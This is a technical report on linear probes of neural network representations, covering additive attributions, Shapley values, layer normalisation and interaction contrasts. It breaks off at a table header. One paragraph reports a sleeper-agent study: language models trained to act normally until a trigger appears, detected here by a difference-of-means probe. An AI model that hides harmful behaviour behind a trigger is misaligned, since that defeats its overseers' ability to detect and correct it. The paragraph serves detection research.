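# Linear probes on learned representations: additive attributions and their causal limits

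## What is a linear probe?

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry information about some property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a review, or whether a statement is true. The network's weights stay fixed during this training. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results together with a learned constant, and its output depends only on that sum. This makes it much simpler than a large network, which may have billions of weights and dozens of nonlinear steps.

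A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (such as replacing every negative number with zero), and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations. For any chosen layer, the part of the network up to and including that layer is the encoder, and the list of activations it produces for an input is the representation, written h. If the list has d numbers, h is a point in d-dimensional space. A network with thirty layers contains thirty encoders, each nested in the next. Language models compute a separate vector for every token (a word or a piece of a word) at every layer, so the researcher must also choose which token's vector represents the whole text, often the last token's.

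### Making a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's representations distinguish favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. She collects 1,500 reviews, runs each through the encoder and stores its representation, say 768 numbers per review. She labels each review by its star rating, +1 for favourable and −1 for unfavourable. She freezes the encoder, so its weights can no longer change. Then she fits the probe's weights on 1,000 of the reviews and tests the probe on the 500 she held back.

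The choice of labels can change a probe's result, and it deserves more thought than it usually gets. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 case in which Nanda and colleagues probed a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that had to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at the fourth layer of the same network rose to 99%. Someone who tried only the black and white labels would have wrongly concluded that a linear probe could not recover the board.

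### From representation to probe score

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It turns a representation into a probability p that the input belongs to the positive class:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here w is a list of d weights, w·h is the sum w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d, and b is a constant. The function σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. To fit w and b on n labelled examples, the software minimises

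(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (α/2n)‖w‖²

The sum on the left is the logistic loss. For each example, the loss is −log q, where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. This is 0.69 for an even guess, 0.01 when the probe gives the correct label 99%, and 4.6 when it gives the wrong label 99%. The term on the right is the L2 penalty, which is proportional to the squared length of the probe's weight vector, and α sets its strength. The documentation for *LogisticRegression* in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, gives the objective in this form. The library applies the penalty by default, with α = 1. Older code sets the inverse, C = 1/α, so a small C means a strong penalty.

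The formula for p also runs backwards. Write s for w·h + b. Then 1 − p = e⁻ˢ/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the ratio p/(1 − p) is eˢ, and taking logarithms gives

log(p/(1 − p)) = w·h + b

The left side is the log-odds of the positive class, so the weighted sum inside the probe is the probe's prediction expressed as log-odds. Scikit-learn returns this sum from its `decision_function` method. This report calls it the probe score.

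A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.50, a score of 2 to 0.88, and a score of −2 to 0.12. Adding 1 to any score multiplies the odds by about 2.72, but the change in probability depends on the starting score. The probability rises from 0.50 to 0.73 when the score goes from 0 to 1, and only from 0.982 to 0.993 when the score goes from 4 to 5. The points with score 0 form a flat boundary (a hyperplane) in the space of representations, and the score of any other point is its signed distance from that boundary multiplied by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector.

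### Why the weights can grow without limit

If a hyperplane puts every positive training example on one side and every negative one on the other, the data are linearly separable, and without a penalty no finite weight vector minimizes the loss. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021), which is mainly about much larger models, gives a short explanation. Doubling any weights that classify every training example correctly keeps each example on its correct side and doubles every score, so the loss falls. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, and it approaches zero without reaching it. With two examples, at h = +1 and h = −1 with matching labels, the average loss is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10.

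In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show that under gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps downhill on the loss, the length of w goes to infinity, but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of w converges to that of the maximum-margin separator, the hyperplane that keeps the nearest training examples as far away as possible. This happens because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score grows, so late in training only the examples closest to the boundary still contribute. After t steps the loss has shrunk roughly like 1/t, but the error in the direction typically shrinks only like 1/log t, so the direction can still be changing when the loss is already close to zero. Soudry and colleagues add that a different optimiser, such as Adam, can change which direction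 the weights approach.

On separable data, then, the size of a probe's score is weak evidence about the representation. If one probe gives an input a score of 6 and another gives it 12, the second may just have trained for longer. The software may not warn the user, since a solver run without a penalty still returns weights when it reaches its iteration limit (100 by default in scikit-learn). An L2 penalty stops the weights from growing indefinitely, because the loss can fall by at most a fixed amount while the penalty keeps rising with the square of ‖w‖. But α then determines the scale, so raw scores from probes with different penalties are in different units. Dividing each score by its probe's ‖w‖ at least turns them into distances.

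This matters because separable data are common in probing, where representations have many dimensions and labelled data are scarce. A weight vector that produces exactly the right label on n examples must solve n equations in d unknowns, where d is the dimension of the representations. If d is at least n and the representations are linearly independent, a solution exists for any set of labels. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this argument to show that such data are separable with high probability.

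A probe can separate randomly labelled examples even when it has fewer dimensions than examples, because each example only has to fall on the correct side of the boundary, not hit an exact value. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) restates an old result by Cover for labels drawn by coin flip: as d and n grow together, the data are almost surely separable when d/n is above 1/2, and almost surely not when it is below. In the film-review example d/n is 768/1,000, so the probe could probably sort all 1,000 training reviews perfectly even if a coin had decided which ones were favourable. Cover's theorem assumes independently drawn points, which the activations of a real network only loosely resemble, so the threshold of 1/2 is a rule of thumb. Even so, accuracy on the training examples is close to worthless as evidence. This is why the example holds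 back 500 reviews, on which a probe trained on coin flips would score about 50%, and part of why careful studies also run control tasks with random labels.

### The difference-of-means direction

There is a way to get a direction without fitting anything. Average the representations of the positive examples to get μ₊, average those of the negative examples to get μ₋, and subtract:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The difference-of-means direction v is the mean representation of one class minus that of the other. The score for a new input with representation h is v·h. If the cut-off is halfway between the two means, the rule assigns each input to the class whose mean is nearer. This method requires no choice of loss, penalty or stopping time.

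It is also closer to logistic regression than it looks. Setting the slope of the penalised objective to zero shows that the fitted weights satisfy

w = (1/α) Σᵢ yᵢ eᵢ hᵢ

where eᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the wrong label on example i. The weight vector is a sum of the training representations, each counted according to how badly the probe does on it. Now make the penalty very strong. The weights shrink towards zero, the probe can no longer tell examples apart, and eᵢ becomes the same for every member of a class. If b carries no penalty, what remains points along μ₊ − μ₋. Make the penalty very weak on separable data, and only the examples nearest the boundary keep a noticeable eᵢ, which leads back to the maximum-margin separator. So α does more than prevent the weights from exploding. It moves the probe between a direction to which every example contributes and a direction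 that a few borderline cases decide.

A difference-of-means probe can work very well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, such as a sign that the year is 2024. The researchers built a difference-of-means direction from pairs of short texts in which the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question like whether it is doing something dangerous. The pairs contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Scores along this direction still separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, where AUROC is the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random untriggered one. MacDiarmid and colleagues offered a possible explanation, which is that the two groups lay so far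 apart in the representation that many directions would have separated them. The result is encouraging for detection, but it is weak evidence that this particular direction represents "danger" in the model.

### Where the method came from

The name goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Barez and colleagues list several other studies, from 2015 onwards, that trained classifiers on network activations to look for linguistic structure. Alain and Bengio contributed a general instrument, which they compared to thermometers placed throughout the network. They fitted a linear classifier at every layer, with the network's own labels as the target, and blocked the training signal so that the probes could not influence the network. The fitting problem is convex, so a poor result cannot come from getting stuck in a false minimum.

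They wanted to explain why a linear classifier does badly on raw pixels but well on late layers, even though layers cannot add information about the input. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so if the pixels show a lion, later layers can only preserve that information or lose it. They proposed that networks reorganise information into a form that a simple classifier can use. A linear probe measures this linear decodability, not the amount of information present.

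Alain and Bengio placed probes before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step in a small network for recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset). When the network had random weights and no training, the probes' test error fell from 8% on the input to 2% on the later features, with most of the gain coming from the first nonlinear step. A probe can therefore do well on a representation that no learning has shaped. After training, the error improved at every layer apart from one small kink.

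Alain and Bengio then probed ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the thousand categories of ImageNet. The probes' validation error was 0.99 at the input, 0.87 after the fourth block, 0.62 after the eleventh and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77. Part of the decline comes from the set-up. To keep the probes to a manageable size, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel into a single number, so the probe at the input received three numbers and the probe at the last block received 2,048. But the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across blocks 8 to 13, which all have 1,024 channels. The network was not explicitly trained to make the classes more separable at intermediate layers, since the loss applies only to the final output.

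In a third experiment, Alain and Bengio used probes to find a fault in a network. They built a 128-layer network for the digit task, far deeper than the task needed, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained, and nothing in its loss indicated a problem. The probes showed that the bypassed half still carried no useful signal.

Freezing the network makes probes faster to train, which helps explain why the method spread. The representations never change, so they can be computed once, stored, and reused for the many passes over the data that training a probe requires. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, but they could read 6,000 stored representations per second from disk.

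In 2025 and 2026, researchers usually probe large language models. They use probes to compare how accessible a property is across layers, to audit representations for sensitive information, to flag suspicious inputs for closer inspection, and to find candidate directions for experiments that intervene on the network. They have moved from probing for digits and parts of speech to probing for properties such as sycophancy, refusal and political perspective, all of which appear in the 2025 work that Lee and colleagues tabulate.

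A finished probe gives a score for each input, an accuracy on held-out data and a list of weights. Can the score be divided among the parts of the representation? What does the accuracy show about the representation, given that random labels can be separable and probes on untrained networks can do well? What can we infer about causes from the weights, given that they form a filter for reading the property out and not the pattern by which the property changes the representation?

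## Why does a linear read-out give additive, signed attributions?

The probe score is a sum, so two lines of algebra are enough to divide it among the parts of a representation. Write f(h) = w·h + b for the score of a representation h, and pick a second representation h⁰, the baseline, to compare it with. Subtracting one score from the other cancels b and leaves

f(h) − f(h⁰) = Σᵢ wᵢ(hᵢ − h⁰ᵢ)

Each coordinate's attribution is the probe's weight on that coordinate multiplied by its value minus its baseline value. The attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score. The sign of an attribution depends on both factors, so a coordinate with a negative weight raises the score if its value is below the baseline. Each attribution involves only one coordinate, so an interaction between two changes to the input must arise in the encoder.

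Take a probe with three weights and b = 0.2:

| Coordinate | Weight | Baseline | Value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The baseline's score is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. Adding the attributions, which sum to −1.7, gives −0.7, the same score as computing w·h + b directly.

People have long read linear models this way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners regularly multiply coefficients by feature values to debug predictions.

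### Compared with what?

The attributions depend on the baseline as well as the weights. With the zero vector as baseline, the first attribution in the example doubles to +1.6, and the attributions sum to the score's fall from 0.2 instead of from 1.0. With (3, 0, 0) as baseline, the first attribution is −0.8, so coordinate 1 now counts as lowering the score instead of raising it, even though the probe, the input and its score are unchanged.

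*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual choices of baseline: the zero vector, the data mean, a sample from the training data, or a structured reference such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. Zero is convenient because the attributions become wᵢhᵢ, but an encoder may never produce a vector near zero. With the data mean, the attributions explain why an input scores differently from an average one. The representation of "a fine film" is the natural baseline for explaining why a probe scores "a dull film" lower.

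Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, such as a black image for an object recogniser, so that the attributions add up to the output itself. This still leaves many possible baselines for a linear probe, because every point on the decision boundary has a score of 0, and different points give different attributions.

A researcher can also average attributions over many baselines. The averaged attributions sum to the score minus the mean baseline score (*Integrated Gradient Correlation*, 2024). For a linear score, using the mean of the baselines as a single baseline gives the same attributions, so one calculation is enough.

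With the data mean as the baseline, each coordinate's signed attributions average to exactly zero over the whole dataset, however heavily the probe weights that coordinate, because hᵢ − μᵢ averages to zero (μᵢ is the mean of coordinate i). Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari (2022), in *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations*, warn about this kind of cancellation when averaging signed attributions, and consider absolute values and variances as alternatives. Either would work for ranking a probe's coordinates across a dataset.

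### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Attribution methods for deep networks often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. On a linear score, however, two of the best-known methods reduce to the formula above.

The first is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as each input changes, but the gradient at a single point can miss a change that has already happened. Their example is the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so at x = 2 the gradient is zero and x gets no credit for the rise. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the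 input:

IGᵢ = (hᵢ − h⁰ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hᵢ (h⁰ + t(h − h⁰)) dt

For a linear score, the derivative with respect to hᵢ is wᵢ everywhere, so its average along the path is also wᵢ and IGᵢ = wᵢ(hᵢ − h⁰ᵢ). Every path from h⁰ to h gives the same attributions, so the debate over what makes the straight path special does not affect linear probes. In that debate, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims and offers new sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method.

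In game theory, the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who cooperate. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses it to explain model outputs under the name SHAP. Here the coordinates are the players and the score is the payoff. The calculation starts with every coordinate unknown, so the expected score is the average score. The coordinates are then revealed one at a time, and each is credited with the resulting change in the expected score. A coordinate's Shapley value is the average of its credits over all possible orders.

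In general, the effect of revealing a coordinate depends on which ones were revealed before it, and 768 coordinates have 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets. For a linear score, the order does not matter if the unrevealed coordinates keep varying as they do across the dataset, regardless of the values revealed so far. Revealing coordinate j then replaces its average contribution, wⱼμⱼ, with its actual contribution, wⱼhⱼ. The change is wⱼ(hⱼ − μⱼ) in every order, so that is also the average over orders.

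Lundberg and Lee state this result as Linear SHAP, and Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) write out the proof in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*. Lundberg and Lee give the starting point of the sum as b, but the total is guaranteed to equal the model's score only if the sum starts from the average score, b + w·μ, as Aas and colleagues have it.

### When the coordinates are correlated

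The coordinates of a real representation are rarely independent, so a second way to handle the unrevealed ones is to update their expected values when a correlated coordinate is revealed. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare this conditional version with the unconditional one on a linear model with weights 1, 2 and 3. The three features have mean zero, and each equals 1 on the input being explained.

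If the features are independent, both versions give 1, 2 and 3. Suppose instead that features 2 and 3 are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. Revealing feature 2 first also raises the expected value of feature 3 to 0.8, so feature 2 is credited with 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4. Revealing feature 3 first credits it with most of feature 2's contribution, leaving only 0.4 for feature 2. The average over the two orders is 2.4 for feature 2 and, by the same reasoning, 2.6 for feature 3. Both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

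Conditional values can also credit a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to health-survey data on 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body mass index (BMI). The conditional values still gave BMI some credit because it correlates with features the model uses, while the unconditional values gave it zero.

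Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between conditional and unconditional attributions should depend on the purpose, and they give an example favouring each. For a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults, they reset each applicant's features to the mean in order of attribution. The unconditional ranking lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster. This result was almost guaranteed with a linear score, because that ranking sorts features by how much resetting them changes the score. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. There the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because the sparse model used only some of the genes in correlated groups.

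*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises the objection that the unconditional version evaluates the model on combinations of features that may not occur in the data. The arithmetic still works for a linear probe, because its formula holds at every point of the space, including any vectors that no input produces. The unconditional version is the better choice if the aim is to explain the probe's score.

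### The split stops at the log-odds

The coordinates' contributions add up for the score, but not for the probability. In the worked example, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.33, a drop of 0.40. Changing one coordinate at a time from the baseline moves the probability by +0.13, −0.35 and −0.23, which adds up to −0.46. The totals differ because the effect of a change in score on the probability depends on the starting score, which depends on the other coordinates.

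One can still split the drop into three parts, but their values depend on the method. Integrated gradients gives +0.188, −0.352 and −0.235. Shapley values from the same baseline are +0.157, −0.337 and −0.218. Both sets add up to the full drop, apart from rounding, and nothing in the probe favours one over the other.

Aas and colleagues also point out that when a probability is split among features, the sum over some of them can easily fall outside the range 0 to 1. They find it more natural to treat contributions as additive in log-odds, but note that people find these contributions hard to interpret. A sensible compromise is to split the score and report the two probabilities alongside it without splitting them.

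### The attributions depend on the axes

If w = (1, 1) and h = (1, −1), with the zero vector as baseline and b = 0, the attributions are +1 and −1, and the score is 0. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes the weights to (0, √2) and the representation to (√2, 0). The score is still 0, but both attributions are now 0. The same score can therefore be reported as two opposing contributions or as none, depending on the coordinates.

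Measuring the probe's performance cannot settle which of these attributions is right. A rotation R preserves every dot product, (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, so it leaves every score and the accuracy unchanged. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty, fitted to the rotated representations, returns the rotated weights, because the penalty depends only on the length of w. If the first axis is rotated to point along w, the first coordinate in the earlier three-coordinate example receives the whole −1.7.

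The usefulness of attributions to individual coordinates depends on whether the axes mean anything in the network. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, argue that this stream has no privileged basis, meaning that one could rotate it, along with every matrix that interacts with it, without changing the model's behavior. If so, an attribution to coordinate 412 of the residual stream mostly reflects an arbitrary choice of axes.

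The MLP block of a transformer layer, by contrast, applies a nonlinear function to each of its neurons separately. This distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, and Elhage and colleagues expect it to encourage features to line up with individual neurons. However, they had little success in interpreting those neurons, so even a meaningful axis may be hard to name.

### Splitting the score over tokens

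Rotating the axes does not change attributions if they belong to whole vectors instead of single coordinates. If h = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K, then w·h = w·u₁ + w·u₂ + … + w·u_K, and each term is a dot product, which does not depend on the axes.

Mean pooling supplies a split of this kind. Some text classifiers average the vectors of all T tokens, h = (h₁ + … + h_T)/T, and fit the probe to the average. Its score is then

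f(h) = (1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b)

The text's score is the average of the scores its tokens would get separately. If a four-token review has token scores of 0.5, −0.3, 3.0 and 0.8, its score is 1.0, and the third token contributes three quarters of that.

Each token score measures the contribution of the vector at a position, which is not the same as the contribution of the word there. A transformer mixes information between positions at every layer, so the vector for "film" may reflect the word "dull" just before it. Deleting a word would also change the vectors of other words, by amounts that cannot be predicted from the token scores.

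The prediction no longer splits exactly across tokens if the probe reads only one token's vector, such as that of the last token or the special classification token in models like BERT. The same read-out can still be applied to every other token. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) does this with the classification heads of fine-tuned language models, running the head on each token's final vector and using the score for the predicted class as that token's importance. These scores need not add up to the prediction, because the head never summed over tokens. The method relies on the idea that the classification token comes to resemble the tokens that contributed most to it, which is plausible but needs testing.

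Abbasi and colleagues tested the borrowed read-out by masking or deleting the top-ranked tokens and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on sentences from film reviews, the average fall was 0.364 with these scores and 0.423 when they also multiplied each score by the length of the token's input embedding. A random ranking gave 0.245 and integrated gradients 0.367. DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through all the layers of BERT, reached 0.574. The borrowed read-out finds tokens that matter, but on this test it did so less well than tracking contributions through the network.

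### Splitting it over attention heads and MLP blocks

The residual stream at a given token is also a sum. It starts as the token's embedding, and each attention head (a component that copies information from one token's position to another's) and each MLP block adds a vector to it. Code for transformers usually hides this addition by stacking the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplying the stack by one matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that splitting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's output by its block and adding the results gives the same vector. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the sum has 144 head vectors, 12 MLP vectors and the embedding, so a probe score on the final stream splits into 157 dot products and some constants.

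The model's own output layer allows the same calculation. A language model computes a logit, or score, for each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's weight vector. Replacing the final vector with one head's output gives that head's contribution to the logit. Elhage and colleagues call this the head's "logit effect", and researchers now usually call it direct logit attribution. It extends an earlier method, the "logit lens" by the LessWrong user nostalgebraist, which applied the output weights to the whole residual stream at intermediate layers rather than to its separate components.

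They studied small models with attention heads but no MLP blocks. In two-layer models they found "induction heads", which search the preceding text for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the logit of the token that followed it. These heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary language statistics don't help.

Induction heads also show that the direct sum misses indirect effects. An induction head finds the right position only because a first-layer head has marked each position with information about the previous token. The first-layer head affects the output by changing where the induction head attends, but the direct sum attributes that effect entirely to the induction head. Large terms can also cancel. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons erase old information by writing its negative into the residual stream, so terms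 of +3 and −3 may reflect information that one component stored and another erased.

Later work has tried to trace the indirect routes. In 2025, researchers introduced attribution graphs. They trained a substitute for the MLP blocks, built from more interpretable features, so that they could also trace the direct effect of one feature on another. The substitute matched the original model's outputs in only about half of cases, so the graph is an exact description of a somewhat different model.

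*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman et al., 2023) applies the additive split to images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Comparing an image with a caption is therefore a linear read-out of the image, up to a rescaling, with the caption's vector as w. The paper writes the image vector as a sum over image patches, layers and attention heads, and uses text vectors to describe what each head contributes. Many heads turned out to specialise in a property such as shape or location. The direct sum leaves out how individual neurons affect the output through later attention heads, which a follow-up by the same group studied.

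### Why layer normalisation has to be frozen

One more step usually stands between the residual stream and the output. Layer normalisation takes a vector x, subtracts the mean of its coordinates, divides by their standard deviation r(x), multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. A researcher can fold the subtraction, the gain and the offset into the read-out's weights and constant once and for all. The division will not fold in, because r(x) changes from input to input. If the stream is the sum of components x₁, …, x_K, the score is

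f = b′ + (1/r(x)) Σₖ w′·xₖ

where w′ and b′ are the weights and constant after folding. Every component appears in its own term, but all of them share a divisor that depends on the whole sum.

Suppose two components write (3, −3) and (−1, 1). Their sum is (2, −2), its standard deviation is 2, and the normalised vector is (1, −1). A probe that reads only the first coordinate gives a score of 1. Normalising each component separately would give contributions of 1 and −1, which add up to 0 instead of 1. Dividing both components by 2 gives contributions of 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to the correct score. Freezing the normalisation means recording r(x) on the actual input and treating it as a constant.

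The frozen terms account for the actual score, but they may not correctly predict what would happen without a component. Removing the second component in the example changes the stream to (3, −3) and raises the standard deviation to 3, so the normalised vector is again (1, −1). The score stays the same, although the removed component had an attribution of −0.5. A related problem arises when comparing two inputs. Each input has its own r, so a component that writes the same vector for both can still be assigned part of the difference in score.

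Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their analysis on the grounds that it merges into neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". This is reasonable for the architecture they describe, which normalises at the start of each layer and leaves the stream a plain sum. A probe that reads this stream before normalisation doesn't require the researcher to freeze any divisor. BERT is harder to analyse because it normalises after each addition. Each block rescales the outputs of all earlier blocks, so the researcher has to freeze a divisor at each normalisation step between the component and the probe.

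### More than two classes

A probe for several classes has a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c for each class. It computes the scores s_c = w_c·h + b_c and turns them into probabilities, p_c = exp(s_c)/Σₖ exp(sₖ). Now add the same vector u to every class's weights. All the scores shift by u·h, the factor exp(u·h) cancels from the fraction, and no probability changes. The data therefore cannot determine any w_c by itself. They can only determine differences:

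log(p_c/p_d) = (w_c − w_d)·h + (b_c − b_d)

Sarpong and Commey follow the common convention of explaining the score of one chosen class, which can mislead for a linear probe. Let w_A = (2, 1) and w_B = (1, 3), and let both coordinates rise by 1 from the baseline. Class A's attributions are +2 and +1, so both coordinates appear to support A. But class B's are +1 and +3, so the attributions for A's score minus B's are +1 and −2, and the second coordinate counts against A relative to B. Adding u = (−2, 0) to both weight vectors changes A's own attributions to 0 and +1 but doesn't change the attributions for the difference.

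Among the equivalent solutions for a multiclass probe, an L2 penalty selects the one whose weight vectors sum to zero over the classes, because it has the smallest total squared length. The software then returns a single answer, in which each class's score is relative to the average over all classes. That comparison may be a good one, but it is easy to overlook that it comes from the penalty. Two-class logistic regression avoids this ambiguity because its one weight vector is already a difference. For a language model's output, the equivalent is to explain the difference between the logits of two candidate tokens.

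### An exact account of the score

The decomposition holds for any weight vector, so the attributions of a probe fitted to random labels add up to its score as exactly as a good probe's do. Two good probes can also divide the same scores differently. If coordinates 1 and 2 are equal on every input in the data, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give identical scores. The first puts all the credit on coordinate 1, the second splits it equally and the third puts it all on coordinate 2. An L2 penalty would select (1, 1) because it has the smallest norm, regardless of how the network computes either coordinate.

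A more serious objection is that gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values can all assign importance to a feature that is statistically independent of the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) collects proofs of this. It happens because even the best possible linear model may use such a feature, called a suppressor variable, to cancel noise in another feature. The attribution then correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but it does not show that the feature carries information about the target by itself. Haufe and colleagues regard the usual axioms for attribution methods as sanity checks that do not define a correct explanation.

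A probe's attributions have a further limit because they describe the probe, not the network. If a head's output adds 1.5 to the probe score, that number depends on the head's output and the researcher's weight vector. Later layers have their own weights and may read the same output along quite different directions.

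## What does the linear read-out isolate, and what does it leave mixed?

A probe's weights stay the same for every input, so a researcher can use it to measure how editing a text changes its representation along one direction. She runs the original and edited texts through the encoder and subtracts the original's probe score from the edited version's. With two edits, she can also check whether their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

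Call the edits A and B. She makes A alone, B alone and both together, which gives four representations: h₀ for the original text, h_A, h_B and h_AB. The interaction contrast is the effect of the two edits made together minus the sum of their separate effects:

I = [f(h_AB) − f(h₀)] − [f(h_A) − f(h₀)] − [f(h_B) − f(h₀)]

= f(h_AB) − f(h_A) − f(h_B) + f(h₀)

Now substitute f(h) = w·h + b. The constant b appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the weights factor out:

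I = w·(h_AB − h_A − h_B + h₀)

The vector in brackets depends only on the encoder. If each edit moves the representation by the same amount with or without the other edit, this vector is zero, so I is zero for every w. A nonzero I therefore means that the encoder combined the edits non-additively.

In the sentence "The plot is dull", edit A replaces "dull" with "gripping", and edit B inserts "not". A sentiment probe might give −3 to the original, +3 to "The plot is gripping", +1 to "The plot is not dull" and −2 to "The plot is not gripping". The interaction I is the score with both edits, minus the score with each edit alone, plus the original score, so I = −2 − 3 − 1 + (−3) = −9. An encoder that only counted words would give I = 0 with any linear probe, because inserting "not" raises the same count by one whichever adjective follows it. The −9 has to come from layers that combine "not" with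 its neighbour.

The derivation needs the same w and b in all four terms. If the researcher fits a new probe for each version of the text, the weights no longer factor out, and I mixes changes in the representation with changes in the read-out.

Biologists apply the same contrast to mutations and call it epistasis. *Linear Fitness Subspace in Protein Language Models Enables Sample-Efficient Directed Evolution* (2026) defines an epistasis residual as the fitness of a mutated protein, minus the fitness of the unmutated one, minus the sum of the effects of the single mutations. For two mutations, this residual equals I with fitness in place of the probe score.

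### The same edits on two scales

Whether two edits interact can depend on the scale. Suppose the four scores are −4, −2, −2 and 0:

| Input | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −4 | 0.018 |
| A only | −2 | 0.119 |
| B only | −2 | 0.119 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.500 |
| Interaction contrast | 0 | 0.28 |

Each edit adds 2 to the score whether or not the other edit is made, so the two don't interact in the score. The interaction of 0.28 in the probabilities comes entirely from the sigmoid.

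Adding a constant to every score can change the contrast in probability. Scores of 0, 2, 2 and 4 give a contrast of −0.28, while scores of −2, 0, 0 and 2 give zero. The constant b cancels in the score contrast but not in the probability contrast, and it depends partly on the share of positive examples in the training set. Two researchers with the same encoder and the same edits could therefore report probability interactions of opposite sign because one of them collected more favourable reviews.

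For small edits, there is a formula for this effect. If A and B change the score by δ_A and δ_B and do not interact in the encoder, the contrast in probability is approximately

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) δ_A δ_B

The factor 1 − 2p is positive below the decision boundary and negative above it, which explains the change of sign.

Statisticians and psychologists have known about the problem for decades. Ai and Norton's *Interaction Terms in Logit and Probit Models* (2003) showed that the coefficient on an interaction term in a logistic regression does not give the interaction in the predicted probability. That interaction can be nonzero when the coefficient is zero, and it can have the opposite sign from a nonzero coefficient.

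Loftus (1978) argued in *On Interpretation of Interactions* that if researchers know only that a measurement rises with the quantity they care about, they can often create or remove an interaction by transforming the scale. They can't remove a crossover, in which the effect of one change reverses direction depending on another. In the negation example, replacing "dull" with "gripping" raises the score by 6 without "not" and lowers it by 3 with "not". No increasing transformation can undo that reversal, so the interaction is also present on the probability scale.

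The score is the right scale for questions about the encoder because it is linear in h. The probability or the flag rate is the right scale for estimating how many more texts a monitor will flag, and an interaction on that scale has real consequences even if the sigmoid produced it. Loftus's warning still applies to anyone who reads the score as an amount of sentiment. A score of 4 need not represent twice as much sentiment as a score of 2, so an interaction without a crossover shows that the representation moved non-additively along w, but not that sentiment itself changed non-additively.

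### Interactions along the probe's direction and outside it

Now let the encoder create an interaction of its own. Take a two-dimensional representation with w = (1, 1) and b = −4, and let h₀ = (0, 0), h_A = (2, 0) and h_B = (0, 2). The scores of these three are −4, −2 and −2, as before. The table compares three possible values of h_AB:

| Encoder interaction | h_AB | Vector in brackets | Contrast in score | Contrast in probability |
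|---|---|---|---|---|
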